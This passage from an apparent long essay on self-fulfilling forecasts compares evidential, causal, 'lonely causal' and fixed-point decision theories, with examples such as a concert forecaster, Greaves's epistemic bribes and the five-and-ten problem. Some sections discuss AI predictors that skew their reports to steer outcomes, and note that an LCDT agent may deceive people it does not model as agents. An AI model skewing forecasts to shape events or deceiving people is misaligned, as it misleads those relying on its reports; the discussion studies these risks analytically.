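In a hypothetical case, a forecaster is asked whether a patient got worse. It can only answer yes or no, and it receives one point for a correct answer. The hospital has already correctly predicted the forecaster's answer and used that prediction to decide how much care to give. If it predicted no, it gave the patient little attention, and the patient had a 90% chance of getting worse. If it predicted yes, it gave the patient more attention, and the chance was 20%.

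A forecaster is right 10% of the time if it says no and 20% of the time if it says yes, so EDT recommends yes, though both options are poor. The causal forecaster can't settle on either. If it is sure it will say yes, it believes the patient had only a 20% chance of getting worse, so no looks better. If it is sure it will say no, it believes the chance was 90%, so yes looks better.

Decision theorists know this pattern from a problem called Death in Damascus. Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will wait for him in that city. The man knows this, and Death's predictions are very reliable. Once he is sure he will stay in Damascus, he has reason to think he would be safe in Aleppo, and the reverse happens once he is sure he will go to Aleppo.

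The causal forecaster is indifferent between yes and no when it is about 57% confident that it will say yes, because it then thinks the patient has an even chance of getting worse. But at that point it is still undecided, and once it becomes sure which answer it will give, it prefers the other one.

If the hospital waited for the real answer before treating the patient, CDT would recommend yes, since saying yes would change the treatment and give the forecaster a 20% chance of being right instead of 10%. The instability arises only when the treatment is already over.

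Letting the forecaster report a probability can also remove the problem. Suppose the hospital adjusts its care gradually, so the chance of getting worse falls in a straight line from 90% at a predicted report of 0% to 20% at a predicted report of 100%. A report of about 53% is then a fixed point, and it is ratifiable. A yes/no forecast allows only the two ends of that line, so there may be no answer that matches the event.

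### Ignoring every influence

The causal forecaster in the concert example knows that its report is evidence about ticket sales and uses that evidence when it predicts what it will say. By contrast, Hubinger and colleagues describe a consequence-blind forecaster, a term they take from *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, as one that never considers how its predictions affect their own likelihood.

In the concert example, a consequence-blind forecaster might treat the advertised figure as an unknown quantity unrelated to its own answer. If it expects that figure to be 50% on average, it calculates a 56% chance of a sell-out and reports 56%. A causal forecaster would notice that this report is further evidence and keep revising its estimate. The consequence-blind forecaster stops at 56%, even though the chance of a sell-out given that report is 58.4%. Its expected score is 0.513, slightly below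 the causal forecaster's 0.520.

So a consequence-blind forecaster can still be inaccurate. This one is off by 2.4 percentage points because of what it assumed about the advertised figure. The evidential forecaster, by contrast, accepts its 12-point error in return for a more predictable event.

It is hard to say exactly what a forecaster would have to ignore. Besides readers' reactions and correlations with similar systems, Hubinger and colleagues mention other AI systems that predict the forecast, and the forecast's effects on which questions people ask next. They say it is unclear whether realistic training would favour a predictor that ignores all of these.

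CDT ignores only the influence that isn't causal. Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, propose a stricter theory, "lonely" causal decision theory (LCDT). An LCDT agent starts with a causal diagram of its situation that marks which points are agents' decisions. It cuts the last link in every path from its own decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own future decisions. For the decisions it has cut off, it uses probabilities based on a fixed prior about what it will do itself. It therefore chooses as if nothing it did could change what any agent decides.

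They test the idea on a guessing game that resembles the eleven-question problem. An agent has to match a person's choice in each of several rounds, and it knows in advance what the person will choose in every round but the last. If the agent has guessed wrong every time, the person will copy its choice in the final round. Otherwise, the person will choose at random. The payoffs reward losing the early rounds on purpose, so both CDT and EDT recommend it. An LCDT agent assumes that its early guesses can't affect the person's final choice, so it guesses correctly in those rounds.

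The agent makes these cuts only while it is deciding. The rest of the time, it can accurately model how its actions influence people. But the restriction hinders the agent when a task depends on such influence. An LCDT agent would see no point in asking someone to open a door, because it would assume that the request couldn't affect whether they did.

The theory also depends on how the diagram represents other agents. If the diagram describes a person as a mechanism with many parts, none of which counts as an agent, LCDT leaves the links in place and the agent may be willing to deceive that person. A similar problem arises for a forecaster. Suppose software buys the concert tickets, and the forecaster doesn't regard the software as an agent. If the forecaster publishes its figure before the concert, it will take its effect on sales into account and report 80%.

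When people buy the tickets, an LCDT forecaster treats their decisions as unaffected by its published figure. Its report then depends on its prior over what it will report. If it expects to report 50% on average, it calculates a 56% chance of a sell-out and reports 56%. If it expects to report 60%, it reports 60%, and the report is accurate. Shimi and Hubinger leave open how an agent should calculate this prior. The choice makes no difference in the problems they consider, but it matters here because the buyers' decisions help determine whether the report is accurate.

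A predictor can also forecast its own influence while being indifferent to it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consequence-invariant" training, in which a predictor learns from a fixed set of data and is never rewarded or selected for what happens after people use its predictions. The resulting predictor can treat publishing a figure as an intervention and work out what would follow, so each possible figure has a well-defined forecast even if none is a fixed point.

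If there are several fixed points, a separate program chooses between them using explicit rules that people can inspect. If there are none, the program can look for a forecast close to the outcome it would produce. Someone still has to decide whether the newspaper should publish the forecast of a healthy bank or of a collapse, but in this design the predictor doesn't make that choice.

The table gives each forecaster's report in the original concert example, where f(x) = 0.36 + 0.4x. In the middle column, the forecaster publishes its figure beforehand and people buy tickets because of it. In the last column, the promoter has already advertised a correct prediction of the figure, so LCDT has no causal links to cut and gives the same answer as CDT. The reports of 56% assume that the forecaster expects the published or advertised figure to be 50% on average.

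| Forecaster | The report causes ticket sales | The report is only correlated with ticket sales |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 80% | 80% |
| Causal | 80% | 60% |
| Lonely causal (LCDT) | 56% | 60% |
| Consequence-blind | 56% | 56% |

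## Philosophers on beliefs that bear on their own truth

Philosophers have asked whether a rational person should take into account that holding a belief can make it more or less likely to be true, which is much the same question as the one about forecasts. Epistemic decision theory treats each degree of belief, or credence, as an option and accuracy as the payoff. The usual measure of inaccuracy is the squared-error penalty from the eleven-question example.

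Philosophers developed the theory to justify general rules of rational belief, such as the rule that credences should obey the laws of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, these rules mainly govern states whose role is to represent the world. Early versions of the theory assumed that the truth doesn't depend on what you believe. Hilary Greaves (2013) dropped that assumption and found cases in which the theory seems to recommend believing obvious falsehoods.

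### Promotion, Leap and Imps

Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, discuss three of her cases:

- **Promotion.** Alice's boss is insecure and prefers people who lack confidence. Alice can't hide what she thinks, so if her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x.
- **Leap.** Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. His chance of getting across equals his credence that he will.
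- **Imps.** Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with a chance of 1 − 0.5x. Emily needs a credence about the child she can see and one about each of the others.

In all three, the belief causes the change in the chances, so the evidential and causal versions of the theory agree. Both look for the credence y with the lowest expected penalty once its effects are included:

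Promotion: (1 − y)³ + y³

Leap: y(1 − y)

Imps: 1 + 3y − 1.5y²

Alice does best at 50%, where her penalty is 0.25 and her credence matches her chance. Bob does best at 0% or 100%, where his penalty is zero because whichever outcome he is certain of will happen. At 50% his penalty would be 0.25. But every credence Bob could have is a fixed point, so any of them would match his chances.

In Imps, y is Emily's credence about the child she can see, and the formula assumes that her other credences match the resulting chances. If she believes the child is there, each of the ten children has a 50% chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is then 50%, which gives a total penalty of 2.5. If she persuades herself that there is no child in front of her, she incurs a penalty of 1 for that mistake, but all ten children will come out and she can be certain of it, so her total is 1. These totals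 are the same as in the eleven-question problem with a perfect simulation.

Philosophers call this an epistemic bribe: a false belief in one place buys accurate beliefs elsewhere. Its appeal depends on how many children are in the summerhouse. With n of them, Emily's expected penalty is

1 + (n − 4)(y/2 − y²/4)

She does best to believe what she sees if there are fewer than four, and to deny it if there are more than four. With exactly four, every credence has the same expected penalty.

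Emily's best credence also depends on how accuracy is measured. Under the logarithmic score, a credence of zero in something true has an infinite penalty, so she would never lower her credence in the child's existence to zero. But she would still do best to lower it to about 6%, which gives an expected penalty of 4.16, compared with 6.93 for being certain that the child exists. Konek and Levinstein note that, for any measure of accuracy, there is a case in which taking this kind of bribe gives the best result.

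Greaves thinks any plausible theory based on total accuracy will tell Emily to take the bribe. Yet Emily has conclusive evidence that the child is there, and it seems irrational for her to ignore it. If so, rational belief can't just be a matter of getting the most accurate beliefs overall.

### When the belief is only evidence

Greaves also considered a deliberational version of the theory, in which you keep correcting the credence you are inclined to adopt until it is stable, as the causal forecaster does in the concert example. This doesn't help in the original cases, because adopting a given credence has the same effect whatever Emily currently believes, so she has nothing to recalculate.

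The evidential and causal versions disagree if the belief is only evidence of the outcome. Suppose the children have already decided whether to come out, after correctly predicting Emily's credence. Her choice then has the same structure as the eleven-question problem, so she should still deny what she sees under the evidential version, but believe it under the causal version. Once she is sure that she will believe it, she learns that each of the other children has a 50% chance of coming out, and she settles on a credence of 50% for each of them.

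Deliberation makes a difference if we change Promotion in the same way, so that the boss has already made his decision after predicting how confident Alice would be. If she starts with a credence of 30%, by the causal calculation she should keep it. But that credence is evidence that her chance of promotion is 70%, and a credence of 70% would be evidence that it is 30%. Only a credence of 50% is stable, because it is evidence for a chance equal to itself. In Leap, that is true of every credence, so every credence is stable.

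| Case | Belief causes the change: all three versions | Belief is only evidence: evidential version | Belief is only evidence: deliberational version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leap | 0% or 100% | 0% or 100% | Any credence |
| Imps (the visible child) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

### Beliefs that should fit the world

Konek and Levinstein reach the verdicts in the last column even when the belief does cause the change. They argue that Greaves's problem comes from treating a belief as an action. To explain the difference, they use an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping. If the detective writes "butter" when he buys margarine, the mistake is in her record, and she can't correct it by swapping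 what is in his basket.

On this view, an action is good to the extent that it makes the world the way you want it, while a belief is good to the extent that it fits the world as it is. The two kinds of evaluation use different sums. In both, I(p, w) is the inaccuracy of the credences p if the world is w:

Adopting p, as an act: Σ c(w‖p) I(p, w)

Having p, as a state: Σ c(w) I(p, w)

The sum for the state weights each possible world w by c(w), your present credence that w is the actual world, while the sum for the act uses your credence that w would be actual if you adopted p. Using the sum for the act amounts to applying CDT to someone who cares only about accuracy. Konek and Levinstein accept that such a person should take the bribe, but they regard this as practical advice. Someone might likewise have practical reasons to believe that a partner is faithful when the evidence suggests otherwise.

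They propose that a person is epistemically irrational if she prefers another set of credences to her own, or ought to, given her evidence. This test works like ratifiability. If Emily takes the bribe, she knows that all eleven children will be outside, so she should prefer credences of 100% for all of them. Her current credences are therefore defective, even though she couldn't switch to 100% and stay accurate, because believing in the first child would reduce the others' chances to 50%. Bob passes the test with any credence, and Alice passes only at 50%.

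The test is hard to apply to someone who has really taken the bribe. If Emily is certain that there is no child in front of her, she will judge that credence perfectly accurate and won't prefer another. Konek and Levinstein therefore add the principle that when she knows the objective chances, she should use them to estimate accuracy, even if her credences differ. They concede that the principle isn't fully general. It gives the wrong answer if the bribe rewards her for having false beliefs about the chances themselves.

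A second objection is that the test sometimes requires people to give up accuracy they could easily have had. Konek and Levinstein reply with an analogy about presents. You could buy your partner socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks. This would match the present to her wishes more reliably than trying to work out what she wants, but it isn't a good way to choose presents. Epistemic rules, they say, are a means to accuracy only when you get it by fitting your beliefs to the world. The analogy seems right about presents, but their reply also means that accuracy alone doesn't explain the rules, because how you achieve it also matters.

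### What accuracy arguments can assume

In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr presses this point with a case like Leap. Your perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will manage it. Suppose that before you heard this, your credence in success conditional on the teacher's claim was 50%. Conditionalization, the standard rule for learning, requires you to adopt that conditional credence now that you have learned the claim, so you should be 50% confident. But CDT and EDT, with accuracy as the payoff, both require you to be certain of success or certain of failure.

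Carr thinks 50% is at least permissible. You might have good evidence, from experience or from a neuroscientist, that you tend to stay uncertain in such situations. The teacher's information also favours neither success nor failure. It would be strange if the same evidence supported complete confidence in success and complete confidence in failure but nothing in between.

Carr argues that philosophers thought conditionalization always maximises expected accuracy because their calculation, which she calls nonconsequentialist, leaves out the effects of adopting a credence. In the terms used for forecasters, it maximises S(p, q) with q held fixed, not S(p, f(p)). If you are 50% confident about the handstand, the calculation gives certainty of success an expected penalty of 0.5 and a credence of 50% a penalty of 0.25, which implies that you should stay at 50%.

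But you know that if you became certain of success, you would succeed and your penalty would be zero, so 0.5 can't be the inaccuracy you should expect in that case. Carr concludes that the calculation assesses credences as mathematical objects, including in possible worlds where nobody has them.

The calculation can also favour uncertainty about your own mind. Suppose you are 50% confident today that you will have a particular credence tomorrow. Tomorrow, you could be certain and correct about whether you have it, with no accuracy penalty. Yet on the nonconsequentialist calculation you make today, the expected penalty is 0.5 for being certain either way and 0.25 for remaining at 50%.

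Carr's dilemma is that including the effects of belief means giving up conditionalization in some cases, while excluding them means giving up the claim that the rules of rational belief follow from the aim of accuracy. She excludes them, and says that the nonconsequentialist calculation then needs another justification. In a later paper, Carr (2019) again finds that the standard accuracy arguments succeed only with nonconsequentialist theories.

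She agrees with Konek and Levinstein that a rational person can be uncertain about the handstand, but they disagree about what else is permissible. Under conditionalization, your earlier credences determine that you should be 50% confident of success, whereas Konek and Levinstein's test allows any level of confidence.

Measuring accuracy by distance from the objective chance instead of the truth is not enough either. Carr imagines a case in which a credence of 79% would produce a chance of exactly 79%, while any other credence would be 50 percentage points away from the chance it produced. By this measure 79% is the most accurate credence, but it is hard to see how your evidence supports it over any other. Konek and Levinstein's test has the same problem, since only 79% passes it. They could reply that someone who already has a credence of 79% knows that the chance is 79%, which is excellent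 evidence. But this explains why they should keep that credence, but not why anyone should adopt it in the first place.

### When incoherent beliefs are more accurate

Michael Caie (2013) argues that pursuing accuracy can require credences that break the laws of probability. His preferred examples involve beliefs that refer to themselves, such as a belief about the sentence "You are at most 50% confident that this sentence is true." The sentence is false if you are more than 50% confident in it, and true otherwise.

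Carr restates the argument using the example of a handstand that you will manage if and only if your credence in success is 50% or less. The most accurate pair of credences is 50% that you will succeed and 0% that you will fail. You will then succeed, so the penalties for inaccuracy are 0.25 and 0, a total of 0.25. The best coherent pair is 50% for each, with a total penalty of 0.5. The more accurate pair is incoherent because its credences add up to only 50%.

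According to Carr, the philosopher James M. Joyce (2013) replies that we should distinguish choosing a state from the state itself. A causal decision theorist can recommend taking a pill that makes you one-box, yet still call one-boxing irrational. Similarly, adopting the incoherent credences might be a good choice even though they are bad credences to have.

Carr finds this less convincing for the ordinary handstand. Certainty of success is coherent, and its only fault is that you reached it by a bad method of updating. Joyce's distinction would then require us both to recommend the method because it leads to accuracy and to criticise it because it violates conditionalization.

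The self-defeating handstand also raises a problem for Konek and Levinstein, who discuss a version of Promotion with the same kind of threshold. Alice is sure to get the promotion if her credence that she will is below 50%, and sure not to otherwise. Whatever credence she has, she should prefer another, so she can't be epistemically rational. They accept this result and argue that practical life can be just as unfair. Suppose a machine has two buttons and pays more for the one you don't prefer. If you have no preference, it still pays more for one of them. Any preference, or lack of one, is then irrational. A forecaster faces the same problem with the candidate who loses whenever the forecaster gives her at least a 50% chance.

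### From beliefs to reports

If the summerhouse children respond to what Emily says rather than what she believes, she can collect the bribe without deceiving herself. She can report that there is no child in front of her while keeping her accurate belief that there is one. This doesn't break Konek and Levinstein's rule for beliefs, because she still believes what her evidence supports. Her report is an act, and on their account we should judge acts by their effects. If developers optimise a forecaster for the total score of its reports, they give it a practical goal, even though that goal is accuracy.

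A rule about assertion might fill the gap. The *Counterfactualism Handout* defends a view and relates it to Barnett's (2023) idea that you may assert what would be sufficiently likely to be true if you asserted it. Applied to each statement separately, Barnett's idea would forbid Emily from denying that the child is there, since her denial would be false. But it would do little to stop a newspaper from influencing whether a bank has a run. In the earlier example, a forecast that a run is certain makes the chance of a run 94.6%, and a forecast that a run is impossible makes the chance of no run about 92%. If 90% is likely enough, the newspaper may make either forecast.

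The philosophers' theories can still serve as standards for reports. A report would pass Konek and Levinstein's test if no other report looked better given the chances that the first one produces. For a single event, the test selects the fixed points, as the oracle game does, so it couldn't settle which of the three fixed points in the bank example the newspaper should publish. This limitation matters more for a newspaper than for Bob, because other people's savings depend on which forecast the newspaper publishes.

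Carr's nonconsequentialist calculation is closer to what the consequence-blind forecaster does. In her handstand case, the result is also a fixed point, but only because every credence in that case is one. In the concert example, the same procedure gave an inaccurate report.

All of this assumes that the forecaster's beliefs are separate from its reports. This is clearly true of a person who can lie, but a trained system may have no probability for the event other than the one it outputs. If so, rewarding its reports also shapes whatever we could call its beliefs. The system would then be more like the original Emily, who had to change her mind to collect the bribe. A rule requiring it to report what it believes would not prevent the false report.

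## What happens when the forecaster already knows its own output

The forecasters discussed so far compared their possible reports before choosing one. But a forecaster that understands its own workings might be able to predict its report before comparing them. This is a problem for EDT, which needs the probability of the event given each report, including reports the forecaster is sure it won't give.

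### Reports with probability zero

By the usual definition, the probability of an event E given a report R is a ratio:

P(E | R) = P(E and R) / P(R)

In the concert example, a higher report is evidence of higher ticket sales. If the forecaster is certain that it will report 60%, it assigns zero probability to reporting 80%, and so also to reporting 80% and the concert selling out. The probability of a sellout given a report of 80% is the second of these probabilities divided by the first. That is 0/0, so the expected score for reporting 80% is undefined.

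The forecaster can avoid the division by treating conditional probabilities as basic. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) traces this approach to Frank Ramsey, who thought that you can have a degree of belief in q given p without having one in p. The forecaster could then keep the whole response curve, including the parts it expects never to use. But the laws of probability don't require those parts to be right, because they allow P(E | R) to take any value if R has probability zero.

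The forecaster's choice may therefore depend on an arbitrary number. With the quadratic score, a report of 80% scores 0.92 if the concert sells out and −0.28 if it doesn't, while a report of 60% has an expected score of 0.52. The forecaster will stay at 60% if it assigns a sell-out a probability below about 67% given a report of 80%. The correct figure is 68%, but because the forecaster never reports 80%, it gets no data that would correct its estimate.

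This forecaster could stay at any report from 50% to 100% if it made bad enough assumptions about what would happen if it reported something else. Each report in this range has an expected score of at least 0.5, and any alternative would score 0.5 or less under one of the two outcomes, so the forecaster only has to assume that this outcome would have occurred. No assumptions can keep it at a report below 50%, because such a report has an expected score under 0.5 and reporting 50% always scores exactly 0.5.

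### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a similar failure in an agent that reasons by logical proof. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes.

The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y." It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it takes the $5, although you would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

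The proof uses Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if you can prove that "if P is provable, then P is true", you can also prove P. Here, P is the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

1. Suppose that there is a proof of P. The agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
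4. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent proves that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, which is true only because it never takes the $10. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because there is no mistake in the logic. A forecaster that chose its report by this kind of search might likewise prove that if it reports 80%, it scores −0.28, which is true only because it reports 60%.

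The agent's rule is slightly contrived, because it takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. Suppose it instead searches for proofs about what the two options pay, starting with the shortest, and takes whichever option the first proof favours. It will take the $10, because the true payoffs have a very short proof. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they hardly get longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If the world's program calculates the same payoffs in a more complicated way, the agent will find a spurious proof first.

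If no real system can be certain of what it will do, every conditional probability has a value, but an agent can still avoid an action for a terrible reason. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It avoids the right-hand path because it expects going right to come with insanity and the trouble that insanity brings. A forecaster that would report 80% only because of a bug might similarly expect that report to come with the bug's other effects.

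### Occasional random reports

One repair is to make the agent occasionally choose at random (epsilon-exploration). If the agent faces similar choices often enough, it will then see what each option leads to. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate kind of case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One rule that works is for the agent to take a different option whenever it becomes too sure of its choice.

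One problem with a forecaster's random reports is that anyone who relies on them is relying on meaningless numbers. Another is that a random choice may have different consequences from the same choice made on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the applicant's character and wants someone who wouldn't steal. A purely random theft may not show up in the applicant's character, so stealing may look profitable. But an applicant who steals as a matter of policy won't get the job.

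The concert forecaster has this problem too. Suppose the promoter can predict its ordinary report of 60% but not its random ones. He advertises 60% every time, so when the forecaster randomly reports 80%, the concert has a 60% chance of having sold out, not 68%. The forecaster will conclude from its record that its report makes no difference and keep reporting 60%, as a causal forecaster would.

If the forecaster's ordinary report had been 80%, the concerts would have had a 68% chance of selling out, regardless of what it said when it reported at random. It would then have had reason to lower its ordinary report to 68%, and eventually to 60%.

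The result is different if the forecaster publishes its reports before the concert and ticket buyers can't tell which ones are random. People then buy as many tickets after a random report of 80% as after a deliberate one, and the forecaster learns the original curve. Exploration is therefore a good way to find out what reports cause, but it can remove the correlation that EDT and CDT disagree about.

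### The tickle defence

Some defenders of EDT have argued that self-knowledge is an advantage. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem you feel a tickle in your finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once you know whether you feel it, taking one box gives you no further evidence about the money, so EDT recommends taking both.

The condition for this is that the tickle "screens off" the state from the act:

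P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

Here S is the state of the world, A is the act, and T is what you have observed about yourself. If the condition holds for every act, EDT and CDT use the same probabilities and give the same recommendations.

Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey proposed that your own beliefs and desires can serve the same purpose as a literal tickle, and Eells called a proposition about them a "metatickle". In his view, whatever enables Newcomb's predictor to foresee a rational person's choice must work by giving that person certain beliefs and desires. If you know those beliefs and desires, you already have all the evidence your choice could provide.

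The concert forecaster might know enough about itself to work out which figure the promoter advertised. If the figure was 60%, the chance of a sell-out is 60% whatever the forecaster now reports. The response curve is flat, so the best report for both the evidential and the causal forecaster is 60%.

In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) criticizes Eells and Jeffrey for saying too little about how a person reaches this state of self-knowledge. Brian Skyrms had already shown why this matters, using a model in which you start out unsure what you will choose and become more confident of whichever option currently has the higher evidential value. The correlation between your choice and the money fades as you approach certainty about what you will choose.

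Suppose you start out evenly divided. The correlation is strong, so you lean towards taking one box. But as you become more certain, the correlation weakens. With the usual payoffs, one-boxing has the higher evidential value only while the million is more than 0.1 percentage points likelier if you one-box than if you two-box. When the difference falls to 0.1 points, the options have equal value and you stop, almost but not completely certain that you will take one box. You end up taking both boxes only if you were already close to certain that you would, so EDT and CDT don't reliably agree.

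Huttegger changes one assumption by having the correlation fade throughout deliberation, whichever way you are leaning, because you are learning about your own attitudes. Once it has gone, it doesn't come back. You may lean towards one-boxing at first, but when the two options reach equal value, you still have more to learn about yourself. The correlation keeps shrinking, two-boxing becomes the more valuable option, and you end up certain that you will take both boxes. He argues that someone who stops at the point of equal value, as in Skyrms's model, has stopped deliberating too soon.

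David Lewis accepted that a fully rational person with perfect self-knowledge couldn't face a Newcomb problem, but he objected that decision theory should also guide people who fall short of this. Huttegger replies that the same objection applies to CDT, which requires people to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis. He says we should compare the best version of each theory to find out which is the better guide.

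He concedes that the defence fails if the predictor knows more about how you decide than you can find out by reflection. But then you must believe that something other than your beliefs, desires and standard of choice influences what you do. Huttegger says such a person doesn't act with "integrity".

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing wins as soon as the difference falls below 0.1 percentage points, even if some correlation remains. A forecaster can choose from a continuous range of reports, so partial self-knowledge has a partial effect. If self-knowledge halves the slope of the concert curve from 0.4 to 0.2 and leaves the fixed point at 60%, the best-scoring report falls from 80% to about 63%. With a slope of 0.1, it is about 61%.

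### Facing a copy

An exact copy is a harder case for the tickle defence, as with the forecaster whose copy has already published a forecast about the bank. If the forecaster inspects its own state, it also learns the copy's state. But whether this screens off its report depends on how much of that state it observes.

If the forecaster observes everything that determines its report, it knows what it will say and what the copy said. The screening-off condition then holds for the report it will give. For every other report, the left-hand side of the formula is undefined because its denominator is zero, which is the first problem again.

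Suppose instead that the forecaster observes its beliefs and aims but hasn't yet calculated its report. The copy started from the same beliefs and aims and did the same calculation, so the forecaster's report is still evidence of what the copy said. The condition fails, and EDT still recommends steering. This can happen even if the forecaster acts with integrity in Huttegger's sense, since only its beliefs, aims and decision rule affect the report. His defence needs the correlation to fade while the forecaster deliberates, and it is hard to see why it would with an exact copy.

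The condition can hold if the forecaster and its copy differ by chance in the last step. Suppose that both arrive at 60% and then add independent random errors. Once the forecaster knows about the 60%, reporting 61% gives it no evidence about the copy's error. If both used the same random numbers, the report would be evidence about the copy's error.

### Can you predict a choice while making it?

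Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn would object that a forecaster choosing its report shouldn't assign probabilities to its reports. Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis, that a person making a choice gives no option a probability of zero or one, from a strong thesis, that the person gives the options no probabilities at all.

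Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) defends the strong thesis with an argument about bets. Suppose a forecaster prefers reporting 60% to reporting 80%, and you offer it a bet that returns one point if it reports 60%. It can choose to both accept the bet and report 60%, so it should be willing to stake up to the full point. If its probabilities are the rates at which it will bet, it must be certain that it will report 60%.

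On Levi's version of the weak thesis, reporting 80% is then no longer a real option. The same argument applies to every option that isn't among the best, so a principle of rational choice would have nothing left to rule out. Levi thinks this makes such principles empty, though he doesn't call it contradictory. His solution is to stop assigning probabilities to one's current options.

Rabinowicz replies that accepting a bet and an act as a package doesn't show how likely you think each part is. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but she won't want to accelerate if she has any doubt that she will change lanes. Levi answers that there is no room for doubt, because the person chooses the bet and the act together.

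Rabinowicz accepts that a person's bets on their own acts can't measure how likely they think those acts are, since offering the bet may change what they do. But he concludes only that betting rates aren't always a good measure of belief. This seems the better conclusion, because many things are hard to measure without disturbing them.

Spohn also argues, more simply, that you choose the option you like most however probable it is, so its probability has no use. Rabinowicz gives two uses for such probabilities. You can spend less time on options you are unlikely to take, and changes in your expectations explain why people in cases like Death in Damascus keep changing their minds. The second use applies to the causal forecaster in the concert example when it corrects itself from 50% to 60%. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek answers a wider range of arguments for the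 thesis and suggests many other roles for these probabilities. According to Vavova, he thinks the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and has absurd consequences.

The strong thesis would be especially awkward for a forecaster because, as Rabinowicz points out, it extends to any event whose probability depends on the choice. Suppose the concert forecaster is considering only reports of 60% and 80%, for which the chances of a sell-out are 60% and 68%. If it believes the overall chance of a sell-out is 62%, that implies a 25% probability that it will report 80%. So if it can't assign a probability to its report, it can't assign one to the sell-out either.

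This is a bigger problem for the causal forecaster than for the evidential one. EDT needs only the chance of a sell-out given each report, and Rabinowicz argues that the forecaster can have those conditional probabilities without assigning probabilities to the reports themselves. When the report is evidence about a sell-out but doesn't affect it, CDT needs the overall chance of a sell-out, which the forecaster can't have if the strong thesis is true.

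Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words. For Ramsey, what you are about to do is something you make true rather than discover, and you have no belief about it until you form an intention. James Joyce (2002) counts the intention as partly a belief. He thinks that as you come to prefer an option, you become more confident that you will choose it, and this confidence is justified because it helps to make itself true. Ramsey and Joyce agree that while deliberating, you may set aside the ordinary evidence about what you are likely to do.

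### Certain but still up to you

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that being completely certain what you will choose needn't stop you from choosing it. She argues that you can use evidence to answer whether you will do something, but that this doesn't settle whether to do it, which you decide based on reasons for acting.

In one of Hieronymi's examples, you pay neuroscientists to ensure that you will decide to go for a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning, you decide to stay on the sofa. You remain confident that the scientists will change your mind, and at 7:30 you think you may as well go. Hieronymi sees no reason you must lose your confidence in them before you can make the decision.

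She thinks the opposite view comes from confusing what is certain with what is beyond your control. If you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever you do, the outcome is uncertain, but you have nothing to decide. You can be sure that you will marry your partner even though it still depends on your decision. In her view, trouble comes only when you predict that you will do something you think you shouldn't, like a procrastinator who knows that he won't write the review he ought to write.

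A forecaster could therefore be certain that it will report 60% and still report it because of its expected score. But Hieronymi's argument doesn't provide an expected score for reporting 80%. She says you can settle a question without seriously imagining the other answer, as you can settle whether twice two is four. This is plausible for a person with good reasons to marry. But a forecaster that chooses by comparing expected scores needs a score for the alternative, and being certain of its report can leave it without a reliable one.

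### Choosing among self-consistent beliefs

Fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, tries to make a virtue of beliefs that make themselves true. Demski set it out in 2023, drawing on ideas from Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and others. The agent doesn't start with fixed probabilities. It starts with a function b, which takes any set of probabilities p that the agent might adopt and returns the probabilities that would be correct if it adopted them. For a single event, b does the same job as the response function f. The agent then follows two rules:

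1. It considers only fixed points, where b(p) = p.
2. Among these, it adopts the p with the highest expected utility, using the probabilities in p itself.

As with f, a continuous b always has a fixed point.

The theory doesn't need a separate list of actions. Suppose a robot's motor runs whenever the robot is more than 75% confident that it will, and otherwise stays off. The robot can hold either of two self-consistent beliefs, that the motor will certainly run or that it certainly won't. It moves by adopting the first. The robot can therefore know what it will do and still choose, because it chooses by adopting the belief.

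FixDT also avoids dividing by zero. EDT evaluates every option from a single set of probabilities, in which some options may have probability zero. FixDT evaluates each option from a fixed point where that option has probability one.

The other main difference is that EDT allows a forecaster to report something it doesn't believe. In the bank example, the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table compares the two theories for a forecaster that wants a high quadratic score and for one that wants to prevent bank runs.

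| Aim | EDT's report | Chance of a run | FixDT's report | Chance of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100% | 94.6% | 10% or 90% (a tie) | 10% or 90% |
| Fewest runs | About 1% | 8.1% | 10% | 10% |

Under EDT, both forecasters give up accuracy to get a better result. Under FixDT, they get the best result that an accurate report allows.

### Learning which beliefs come true

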